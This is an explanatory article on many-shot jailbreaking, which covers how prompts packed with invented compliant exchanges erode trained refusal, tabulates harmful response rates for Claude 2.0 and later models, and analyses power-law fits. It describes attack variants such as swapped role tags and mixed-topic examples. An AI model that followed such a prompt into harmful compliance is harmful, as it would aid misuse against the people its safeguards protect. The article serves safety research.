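# Many-shot jailbreaking: how harmful compliance grows with the number of examples in the prompt

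## Background on in-context learning and trained refusal

A jailbreak is any prompt that gets an AI language model past the safeguards its developer put in place. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with dozens to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. A model that would have refused the request without these examples becomes likely to answer it. Researchers led by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, named and measured the method in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024). They found that its effect grows with the number of examples along a simple curve called a power law. The method relies on the model's ability to pick up a task from examples, which users want, and doesn't change the model itself.

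### How a language model continues text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces a sentence or a page. The model also assigns a probability to any complete answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from everything before it. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1.

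Developers first train a "base" model to predict a huge body of text, then train it further on conversations to produce a chat model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, stresses that the chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Before the model runs, software combines the list of messages into one string and adds tags that mark who is speaking. The usual roles are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for standing instructions. The software often adds a final tag that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that tag, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

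Role tags indicate a message's authority as well as its speaker. OpenAI (2025) defines five roles in the message format for its open gpt-oss models. When instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and then tool messages (output from outside programs). Many formats reserve special tokens for the boundaries between messages, but Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models also use the style of the text to identify the speaker.

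A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Standing instructions, earlier turns, pasted documents and the latest request all share this space, so the window limits how many examples a prompt can hold.

### Learning from the prompt alone

In-context learning means picking up a task or behaviour from the prompt alone, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard account is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3. Its example is a prompt that opens with an instruction to translate English to French, continues with pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and stops after "cheese =>". The most likely continuation is then "fromage".

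Each example in a prompt is called a shot. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window, about 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the few-shot prompt.

"Learning" may not be the right word, because a list of word pairs might teach the model something new or might only single out translation from the many things it could already do. Brown and colleagues deliberately left that question open, though *The Prompt Report* (2024) says practitioners often use the term for cases where a model seems to learn a new task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the process as pattern completion. After several English sentences with French versions, a French sentence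 continues the pattern and another English one does not. If examples mainly select among existing abilities, a jailbreak prompt full of compliance only has to make compliance the expected next step and need not teach the model anything harmful.

### How training teaches refusal

A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in post-training, a later stage that also teaches the model to assist users.

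Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler part. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the wanted reply more probable, given the request and the preceding tokens of the reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training set with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

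Reinforcement learning trains a model using judgements of its replies instead of example answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at Anthropic. Paid workers talked to a model and saw two candidate replies at each step. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers trained a second model, the preference model, to predict such choices, and used its scores as rewards while training the assistant. A preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. One trained on both could reward helpful answers to ordinary questions and also favour polite refusal of harmful requests.

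Models learn to refuse based on features of the text, which are an imperfect guide to harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes needless refusals to the innocent phrasing that harmful training requests also contain. The model comes to associate that phrasing with refusal, then refuses harmless questions worded in a similar way. Models can also make the opposite error. In a comparison in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 refused a technical question whose wording suggested bad intent but fully answered a neutrally worded question that sought the same information.

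OpenAI changed its method for GPT-5 partly for that reason. Yuan and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplied the scores, whereas the earlier method rewarded a correct decision to refuse or comply. Under the new method, a clearly unsafe reply gets no reward however useful it is, while a partial answer or a refusal with good alternatives can still get a high one. "Refusal training" therefore now covers more than teaching a model to say no, but the many-shot experiments of 2024 tested models from before this change.

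These methods make harmful answers improbable, but the model can still produce them. Short test conversations cannot show how improbable those answers remain when the prompt contains a great deal of evidence that a harmful answer comes next.

### From a few examples to hundreds

Researchers had tried the idea on a small scale before prompts could hold hundreds of examples. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) listed a technique they called "few-shot hacking" in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, a classification of jailbreaks first posted that May. They illustrated it with a model meant to label sentences as positive or negative. A few examples with the labels reversed change what the task appears to be, and the model may go on labelling wrongly.

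In October 2023, Wei, Wang and colleagues applied in-context learning to refusal in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their "In-Context Attack" placed a few examples of an assistant answering harmful requests before the real request. They reported that the attack succeeded against GPT-4 on 81% of requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests. They also tried a defence that used examples of refusals instead.

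Context windows were also growing quickly. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's announcement post, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By April 2024 some held a million or more, the length of several long novels, and Anil and colleagues cite a Google system with 10 million. Million-token windows are now ordinary. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (March 2026) announced the end of the surcharge for long prompts on those two models, and its *Models overview* lists a million-token window for all four models in its latest line-up, including the smallest.

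The many-shot attack extends the few-shot attack to longer prompts. The attacker writes the whole dialogue inside a single prompt, so the model never gave the replies attributed to the "assistant". Anthropic reported that the model would probably still refuse after a handful of these exchanges, but that it complied when the prompt contained far more, up to 256 in its tests. This is slightly at odds with the high success rate that Wei and colleagues reported for short prompts, but the teams attacked different models with different requests, and the number of examples needed may well vary between models. Anil and colleagues noted that the plain form of the attack required access through a developer API, because consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history.

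Anthropic published its findings on many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024. It had already briefed other AI developers and academic researchers in confidence, and had put some mitigations into its own systems. It said it was publishing because the problem was hard to fix and more people should work on it, because developers ought to get used to sharing such findings, and because the attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon. The last reason is the most persuasive, since a shorter version of the attack had been in the open literature for months and context windows were growing. Anthropic added that, in its view, the models of the time did not pose truly catastrophic risks but future ones might, so 2024 was a good time to look for a remedy. The full paper appeared that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

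### Measuring how close a model is to complying

A simple way to measure a jailbreak is to sample many answers to the prompt and have a judge, usually another model, classify each one. The harmful response rate is the share of answers the judge classifies as harmful compliance. This measure is easy to understand, but it can miss large changes when harmful answers are rare. If adding examples raises the chance of compliance a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, a tester who samples a hundred answers before and after will most likely see no harmful answer either time.

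Anil and colleagues therefore also used the negative log-likelihood, or NLL: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular answer. An answer with probability 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69, and an answer with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6. Lower means more likely, and zero means certain. In the example above the NLL falls from 13.8 to 6.9, which is easy to detect. For n shots the quantity is

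NLL = −ln P(harmful answer | n example exchanges, final request),

averaged over many requests and many sets of examples. Nobody has to wait for the model to produce the answer. The experimenter supplies a harmful answer written beforehand and reads off the probability the model gives to it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same quantity in the other direction, since it trains a model by lowering the NLL of the refusals in its training data.

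NLL has its own drawback, which is that it sums the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens, so long answers have large totals. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has an NLL of about 139. The model will almost never produce exactly that text, but it might readily produce another answer that is just as harmful. NLL is good for tracking change as shots are added but a poor guide to how often a model complies, which still has to be measured by counting harmful answers.

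In probability theory, a prior is the probability assigned to something before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account. Wei and colleagues suggested thinking of a model as a mixture of a harmful mode and a safe mode. In this view, the weight of the harmful mode acts as a prior, which safety training pushes as low as it can.

To illustrate the update with invented numbers, suppose the harmful mode starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each example of compliance is four times as probable under the harmful mode as under the safe one. One example multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 99, which raises the probability of the harmful mode to 3.9%, so the model would still probably refuse. After five examples, the odds are 1,024 to 99 and the probability is 91%. With a lower starting probability, it would take more examples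 to reach the same level.

Real models may not behave this way. Training might give them a low prior on complying that enough evidence always overcomes, or it might change how much the examples count as evidence. Experiments on many-shot jailbreaking therefore have to establish how compliance grows with the number of shots and what that growth implies about refusal training.

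## How deployed models respond as the examples multiply

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, all from the same period. These models are long out of date, so their response rates are of historical interest only. But the experiments remain the most detailed public record of how a model's answers change as a many-shot prompt gets longer, and later studies borrow heavily from their design.

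An unreleased "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, wrote hundreds of example questions with compliant answers. The researchers shuffled these pairs, laid them out as a dialogue and put the test question at the end.

### What the researchers asked

For one set of test questions, Anil and colleagues had the helpful-only model write harmful requests that would break the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about 2,500 in each of four categories. They then picked 200 at random from each category and checked by hand that a direct answer would be harmful. The results cover violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.

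A different set, from an earlier collection by Perez and colleagues, contains yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. In the examples, the "assistant" always gives the answer that fits the trait. These questions measure whether a model takes on a character and don't involve dangerous information.

The researchers also used 568 harmless questions that people had written to train an assistant. In the examples, the "assistant" answers with insults. The final question gives the model no reason to refuse, so the test measures whether it copies the abusive manner of the earlier replies.

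To count harmful answers to the harmful requests, Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and asked it to classify each response as a refusal or as potentially harmful. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers. That is accurate enough to detect a rise from almost nothing to 50%, but not to distinguish 0.4% from 0.8%, because the classifier's errors are larger than that difference.

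### Harmful requests put to Claude 2.0

The table gives the harmful response rate in each category, as Anil and colleagues reported it.

| Category of request | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples | 205 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39% | 1.17% | 5.86% | 18.36% | 36.72% | 51.17% | 72.66% |
| Discrimination | 0.39% | 0.78% | 1.95% | 8.20% | 33.20% | 64.45% | 67.58% |
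| Illegal or regulated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 11.72% | 31.25% | 39.84% | 57.42% |
| Violent or hateful | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 3.91% | 13.67% | 28.91% | 39.06% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each one probably comes from 256 answers, with 0.39% representing one harmful answer. A rate near 50% would then have a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, and the trend is far too large to be noise. Anil and colleagues published no error bars, explaining that they were interested in trends rather than precise numbers. They used the same final questions at every length and lengthened prompts by adding examples at the front, so the differences between columns do not come from different questions.

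Anthropic said that harmful answers become more likely once the number of examples passes "a certain point". The table seems to put that point between 8 and 32 examples, depending on the category. But this threshold is partly an effect of counting answers, which misses changes while harmful answers are still rare. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers was already falling over the first few examples, which means the model was becoming more likely to comply well before the counts could show it.

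The rate of harmful answers varied considerably by category. It passed 18% for deception at 32 examples but was still below 14% for violent content at 64. Even with 205 examples, Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answer to about six in ten of the violent or hateful requests. These rates are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether the model would sometimes answer any of the requests or would reliably answer some and refuse others. This matters because an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly.

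The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, about 340 per example, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau. That is clearly right for deception, where harmful compliance rose 21 points between 128 and 205 examples. For discrimination, it rose only three points over the same range, which is within sampling error, so that curve could have been flattening.

### Personality questions and insults

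The attack worked much more completely on the personality questions. Anil and colleagues reported that all five models gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time with more than 128 examples, though Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens restricted how many examples its prompt could hold. Claude 2.0 did the same for four other traits. But a yes/no answer is a single word, and a model answering at random would pick the malevolent option about half the time. Raising that rate to nearly 100% is much easier than getting a model to write several paragraphs that it was trained not to write.

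This was also the only test on which the researchers compared the five models. They measured the rates for harmful requests and insults only on Claude 2.0, so the experiments don't show whether GPT-4, for instance, would have complied with harmful requests as often. They left out Google's models because they needed the probabilities of particular answers, which they could not get for those models.

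Insults took the fewest examples to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. With 8 examples, it gave harmful answers to at most about 1% of the harmful requests. One plausible reason is that a question about opera has none of the features that a model learns to associate with refusal, even though training had presumably made rudeness unlikely in general.

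Even for a single model, the number of examples needed for many-shot jailbreaking to work depends on the behaviour. It also depends on what counts as working, which can mean anything from a third of the answers being harmful to nearly all of them.

### A separate run on HarmBench

Another part of the same team repeated the experiment with separate code, testing Claude 2.0 through Anthropic's public API. Anil and colleagues used the 200 "standard" requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests that researchers use to compare jailbreaks under the same conditions. These requests cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, harassment, other illegal activities, misinformation and general harm.

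With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get it past another, was the best of the earlier methods that HarmBench had tested on Claude 2.0, and it had succeeded on 2%. Human-written jailbreaks had not succeeded on any.

The comparison may even understate the gap, because GPT-4 graded the many-shot answers and was somewhat less likely to label an answer harmful than HarmBench, whose labels produced the 2% figure. On a large set of earlier responses, GPT-4's labels matched HarmBench's 91% of the time. In 77% of the disagreements, HarmBench's label was the harmful one.

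The 31% figure is lower than the average of about 46% for the four categories in the table at the same number of examples. The questions, judge and examples all differed, so it's hard to say which of these mattered. The examples for this run were compliant answers from 18 models in HarmBench's published tests, while the main experiments used answers from one helpful-only model. Answers from a single source tend to share a style, which might make the pattern easier to continue. The categories with the lowest success rates also had few distinct requests in HarmBench, so they appeared rarely among the examples. Anil and colleagues warned against reading those low rates as evidence that the model was robust in those categories.

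Researchers at the company that had discovered the attack ran this replication, which they called "unofficial". It still rules out one team's private questions or a quirk in its code as the source of the effect.

### Changing the labels on the speakers

The standard prompt labels each turn with the tags the model saw in training. If the attack depended on those tags, a developer could look for long runs of them or stop users from typing them. Anil and colleagues therefore tried the insult questions with the user and assistant tags swapped, translated into another language, or replaced with "Question" and "Answer".

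The researchers compared results using the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the insulting answers, which falls along a nearly straight line when plotted against the number of examples with both axes logarithmic. The line's intercept reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few examples, and its steepness, the exponent, reflects how quickly further examples make that answer more likely. Changing the tags shifted the intercept substantially but barely affected the exponent. If anything, the change made the insulting answers more likely. The researchers suggested this was because the altered dialogues looked unlike anything in the model's safety training.

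The researchers also examined how the model internally represents unfamiliar role labels. From 1,000 ordinary conversations, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activity at the user tag and at the assistant tag, which gave them a direction that separates the two roles. They then replaced the tags in other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of fruit, and measured how far the activity at each new label pointed in that direction. Within the first few exchanges, the label on the assistant's turns came to resemble the assistant tag, and the other label came to resemble the user tag. This also happened when the conversation opened with a message from the assistant, which the model would not normally see, although the representations were reversed at first.

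So the model identified the speaker from the conversation itself. This fits Edelman and colleagues' finding that models use a text's style, as well as its tags, to identify the speaker. The attack therefore can't depend on the exact tags, and a filter that searches for repeated tags would catch only the most obvious version.

### Changing the topic of the examples

In most of the experiments, the examples came from the same category as the final request. Claude 2.0 might therefore have been learning to answer questions in that category, such as deception, or it might have been learning that the assistant answers any question.

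Anil and colleagues kept deception as the topic of the final request and varied the examples. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category, but it worked about as well with examples from all the categories except deception as with examples of deception.

The result makes sense if the examples serve as evidence of what kind of assistant is speaking. A hundred answers about discrimination could come from an assistant that answers harmful requests only on that topic, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a request to deceive someone. Answers on several unrelated harmful topics are hard to explain unless the assistant answers everything.

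The researchers repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target. For most categories, leaving the target category out of the examples reduced the success rate, but the rate still climbed steadily as the number of examples grew. In the HarmBench run, examples from the same category as the request helped mainly when there were few of them.

Wei and colleagues had already seen short attacks succeed when the examples covered different topics from the request. This is more worrying in the longer attack, because the people with most to gain from a jailbreak lack the information they are asking for and so can't write examples of it. Anil and colleagues speculated that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak for any request. They did not build or test one, and the weaker results in most categories are evidence somewhat against the idea.

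### Later tests on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same pattern. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the steady fall in NLL on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that the success rate rose with the number of harmful examples for every model and attack type it covers. The success rate also rose with the proportion of examples that were harmful, so mixing in harmless ones weakened the attack.

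The main contrary evidence comes from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's open model family Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The test questions were 50 clearly harmful requests that models refused when asked directly. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, and used GPT-4o as the judge after finding it more than 96% accurate.

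Attack success typically peaked early, at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the longest prompts. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of text length, Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. Success followed the length of the text much more closely than the number of examples. A mixture of harmful topics had no consistent advantage over a single topic, which contradicts the result from Claude 2.0. Examples made of harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and in the Llama models they worked better.

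If harmless examples are just as effective, it's hard to argue that the model is picking up harmful compliance from the prompt. But in the main experiments, each prompt began with an instruction to take on a malicious role, which Anthropic's prompts did not include. That instruction is itself a jailbreak, and the examples may only have affected how well it worked. When Kim and colleagues used an instruction they classed as safe, the models mostly resisted, though somewhat less near the maximum length. Their results are good evidence that length alone can weaken a model's refusals when another part of the prompt already encourages compliance, but weaker evidence about the plain attack, which relies only on the examples.

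Kim and colleagues offered another explanation for the disagreement about whether varied topics help. Their examples came from public datasets, while Anthropic's came from its helpful-only model. If models respond most to unfamiliar kinds of harmful answers, familiar public examples would have less effect. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so the advantage of varied topics is established for Claude 2.0 but remains uncertain for other models.

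The difference in measurement may also matter. Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks, while the steady curves from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show negative log-likelihood (NLL), which can change without a corresponding change in the number of successful attacks.

### What newer commercial models do

Few published studies report plain many-shot results for recent commercial models, and those that do mostly cover models that have since been replaced. The available figures are much lower than those for Claude 2.0.

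Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran the attack on o1-preview and o1-mini, early "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reports "only minor susceptibility". On a set of requests for help with misuse, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. On a reworded version of the same requests, its success rate reached 25%, and extra reasoning time did not seem to help. When the researchers read the answers, it was often unclear whether the model had broken any rule, so the 25% partly reflects how hard the answers were to judge.

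Arithmetic gave a cleaner result, because a wrong answer is indisputable. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers, such as giving 42 every time. The attack succeeded more often with longer passages, but at any given length its success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. The exception was an attack whose examples showed the correct answer multiplied by seven. It failed when the model did very little reasoning, apparently because the model could not work out the pattern well enough to follow it.

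Zaremba and colleagues had not trained the models against this attack. Their arithmetic results therefore suggest that more examples have more influence on a reasoning model too, but that the model can often overcome this influence by working through the problem. It's less clear that this holds for harmful requests, where the model also has to recognise that a rule applies.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures for the plain attack. Without added defences, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, it succeeded on 10.7% against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China. The rates for these last two models started low but still rose as the prompt got longer.

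Small open models complied far more often, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching 63.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B reaching 39.5%. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about how many examples this took. Their main table gives both rates for 32 examples, but in their test of longer prompts, Llama peaks at 64 examples and Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. It's therefore also unclear whether the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from 32 examples. If they do, longer prompts might have produced higher rates.

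The attack is also no longer the most effective method. On Claude 2.0, it outperformed every other attack in the HarmBench comparison by a wide margin. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded on 46% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 57% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly five times the many-shot rates. On AdvBench, plain many-shot prompts succeeded on about 10% of requests to either model. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reported 81% on the same benchmark for GPT-4 with only a few examples. The two studies used different judges and examples, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the success rate has probably fallen.

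None of these figures measures how a complete product responds. Many commercial services put filters around the model, so Kim and colleagues left most of those services out of their study. A low rate measured through an API could result from the model's training, an undisclosed filter, or both.

The newest models in this literature appear in a study of a related effect, in which bad advice in the prompt spreads to answers on unrelated topics. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models just eight examples of bad advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, mostly about other things. When the advice appeared as example exchanges to continue, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often than when the same text appeared as documents to consult. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. Question-and-answer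 pairs also had no effect when a label presented them as bad examples or as other people's cases. The harmful text had this effect only when it was presented as behaviour for the model to continue.

xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of about 11 points for the financial advice. Liu and colleagues also tried other recent systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reported that several models showed no gap at all. That is encouraging, but Claude 2.0 also looked almost perfectly safe on harmful requests with eight examples in its prompt.

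## What the power law says and how well it fits

On every type of harmful task they tried, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic found that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers fell according to a simple formula:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the measurements. If the formula holds, a developer can test a model with a few dozen examples and estimate the effect of several hundred. The formula works best when the harmful answer is a single word and is much harder to interpret when the answer is long.

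### The three constants

C sets the height of the curve. One raised to any power is one, so after a single example the NLL is C + K. A large C means the harmful answer starts out very unlikely. Anil and colleagues treat this height as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples, which is only roughly right because the formula gives an infinite NLL at n = 0.

The exponent α sets how quickly further examples reduce the NLL. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), so with α = 0.7 a doubling removes 38% of that term, whether the prompt grows from 4 examples to 8 or from 128 to 256. Each added example therefore reduces the NLL by a smaller amount as the prompt gets longer.

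K is the level that the NLL approaches as n grows without limit. If K is zero, the probability of the answer approaches 100%. If K is 0.7, the probability can't rise above about 50%, because e^(−0.7) is about 0.5.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives ln NLL = ln C − α ln n. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α and height ln C at n = 1. A positive K makes the line flatten out as n grows.

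### How many examples it takes

To find the number of examples that brings the NLL down to a target L, set K to zero and rearrange:

L = C n^(−α)

n^α = C / L

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

In an invented case, the harmful answer is a single word, C = 5 and α = 0.7. After one example, the word has a probability of e^(−5), or 0.7%. To reach a target of L = 0.1, a probability of about 90%, the formula requires n = 50^(1/0.7), or about 267 examples.

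Suppose a developer retrains the model so that C doubles from 5 to 10. After one example, the harmful answer is about 150 times less likely than before, but the number of examples needed to reach the target rises by a factor of only 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7, to about 720. If the developer leaves C at 5 and halves α, the number rises to about 71,000, because halving α squares the original number. To get the same increase by raising C alone, the developer would have to raise it to 250, which would make the probability of the harmful answer after one example about 1 in 10^109.

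| Examples | NLL (C = 5, α = 0.7) | Probability | Probability if C = 10 | Probability if α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1.89 | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| 16 | 0.72 | 49% | 24% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.27 | 76% | 58% | 31% |
| 256 | 0.10 | 90% | 81% | 49% |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 96% | 92% | 64% |

Doubling C protects better against the shortest prompts, but from 16 examples onwards the lower exponent protects better, and the gap is wide by 256. The difference also affects whether the prompt fits in the context window. At about 340 tokens per example, the average for the harmful requests put to Claude 2.0, 720 examples take up roughly 245,000 tokens and 71,000 take up 24 million, so only the 720-example prompt would fit in a million-token window.

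Anil and colleagues write that raising the intercept by one unit increases the required number of examples exponentially. This is true if the intercept means ln C, the height of the line on the logarithmic plot. With α = 0.7, each unit added to ln C multiplies the required number by about four. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a product with a limited context window, but say a lasting solution would have to lower the exponent or raise K.

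K can also make a forecast from short prompts badly wrong about long ones, even if the formula is exactly right. With a floor of K, the number of examples needed to reach the target L becomes (C / (L − K))^(1/α), provided that L is above K. In the invented case, a K of 0.05 raises that number from 267 to about 720, and with a K of 0.1 no number of examples is enough. Yet after 16 examples, a K of 0.05 changes the NLL only from 0.72 to 0.77, a difference that noise could easily hide.

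### Why compliance rises in an S-shape

As the number of examples grows, the harmful response rate starts near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. It can't follow a power law indefinitely because it can't exceed 100%. The probabilities in the table follow the same S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples, even though the NLL falls by the same proportion from each row to the next. The S-shape comes entirely from converting NLL to probability with P = e^(−NLL). So compliance can rise suddenly without any sudden change inside the model.

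Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reproduced the S-shape on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used yes/no questions about five traits, including psychopathy and narcissism, with between 0 and 128 examples. Because each answer was one word, they could read its probability directly from the model. The probability of the answer that fitted the trait changed slowly at first, rose fastest at around 50% and then levelled off. They described it with this curve:

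ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + γ n^(1−α)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of the trait answer. The constant b reflects how likely that answer is before any examples, and γ sets how much the examples shift it. Bigelow and colleagues assumed that each successive example contributes less, following a power law, and summing these contributions gives the term n^(1−α). If α were zero, every example would add the same amount to the log-odds.

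The curve's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with probabilities that the researchers had held back from the fitting, and 0.96 on a harmless task in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial sentences. The researchers had also altered the model's internal activity by varying amounts, and they held back some of those amounts rather than the longest prompts. The test therefore shows that the curve can fill in missing conditions, which is easier than predicting what happens with more examples. A high correlation is also easy to get here, because any curve that climbs from near 0% to near 100% in about the right place will correlate well with the data. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data.

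A good fit to probabilities also can't establish that the NLL follows a power law. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% look the same on an ordinary plot, but their NLLs are 0.01 and 0.0001, a hundredfold difference. The two formulas disagree in that range because under the power law the NLL falls by a fixed proportion each time the number of examples doubles, while under the S-curve it eventually falls much faster.

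Averaging the NLL across requests can also understate how often the model complies, because the most resistant requests dominate the average. Suppose half of the requests have an NLL of 0.01 and the other half 9.99. The average is 5, which looks like a 0.7% chance of compliance, but the model would comply about half the time.

An averaged curve can have a different shape from all the curves that went into it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this in a different setting, repeated attempts at the same task. The curve for each task was exponential, but the average across tasks followed a power law.

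### Why long answers are harder to interpret

The harmful answers in Anthropic's main experiments are long, so their NLLs are large. For prompts with 1 to 64 examples, the plotted totals for Claude 2.0 range from roughly 400 to 560. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174. Yet with 64 examples, the model complied with 14% to 37% of requests.

The formula for the number of examples doesn't give a useful estimate here. Even if the NLL fell across the whole range of the plot, from 560 to 400 over 64 examples, the exponent would be only 0.08. With those values, reaching an NLL of 0.1 would take more than 10^46 examples, but 128 were enough to get harmful answers to half of the deception requests.

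The mismatch arises because the NLL measures one particular wording. To produce it, the model has to comply and then choose exactly those words. The two probabilities multiply, so their negative logarithms add:

NLL = −ln P(complies) − ln P(these words, if it complies)

Only the first term concerns refusal. The second term can fall simply because the model picks up the length, layout and phrasing of the example answers.

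For long answers, the second term probably accounts for most of the fall. Claude 2.0's harmful response rate on deception requests rose from 0.39% with one example to 36.72% with 64. If every request had the average chance of compliance, the first term would have dropped from 5.5 to 1.0, but the plotted totals for harmful requests drop by tens of units. Anil and colleagues did not separate the two terms, so this is an inference from their figures, and it could be wrong if the chance of compliance on most requests started far below the average.

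Tests with harmless answers support the same conclusion. Examples of harmless answers made further harmless answers more predictable until additional training removed the effect. There was no refusal to overcome on ordinary questions, so the examples must have conveyed something about the answers themselves, such as their style.

The variety of possible wordings also puts a floor under the NLL. Even a fully compliant model would give any one version of a long answer a low probability, so K must be well above zero. The floor can make the slope on a logarithmic plot misleading. For instance, with C = 200, K = 350 and α = 0.3, the NLL falls from 550 to 407 between 1 and 64 examples. A straight line through those two points has an exponent of 0.07, less than a quarter of the true value, and at 8 examples the curve is only about 3% below the line. Anil and colleagues point out that the exponents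 for the four harmful categories are similar despite the difference in content, but some of that similarity could come from the floor.

Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* uses the average NLL per token, which makes long and short answers easier to compare. On one set of harmful requests, the researchers estimated that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began to comply when this average reached about 1.0. They used that threshold to estimate the effect of prompts too long for the model's context window.

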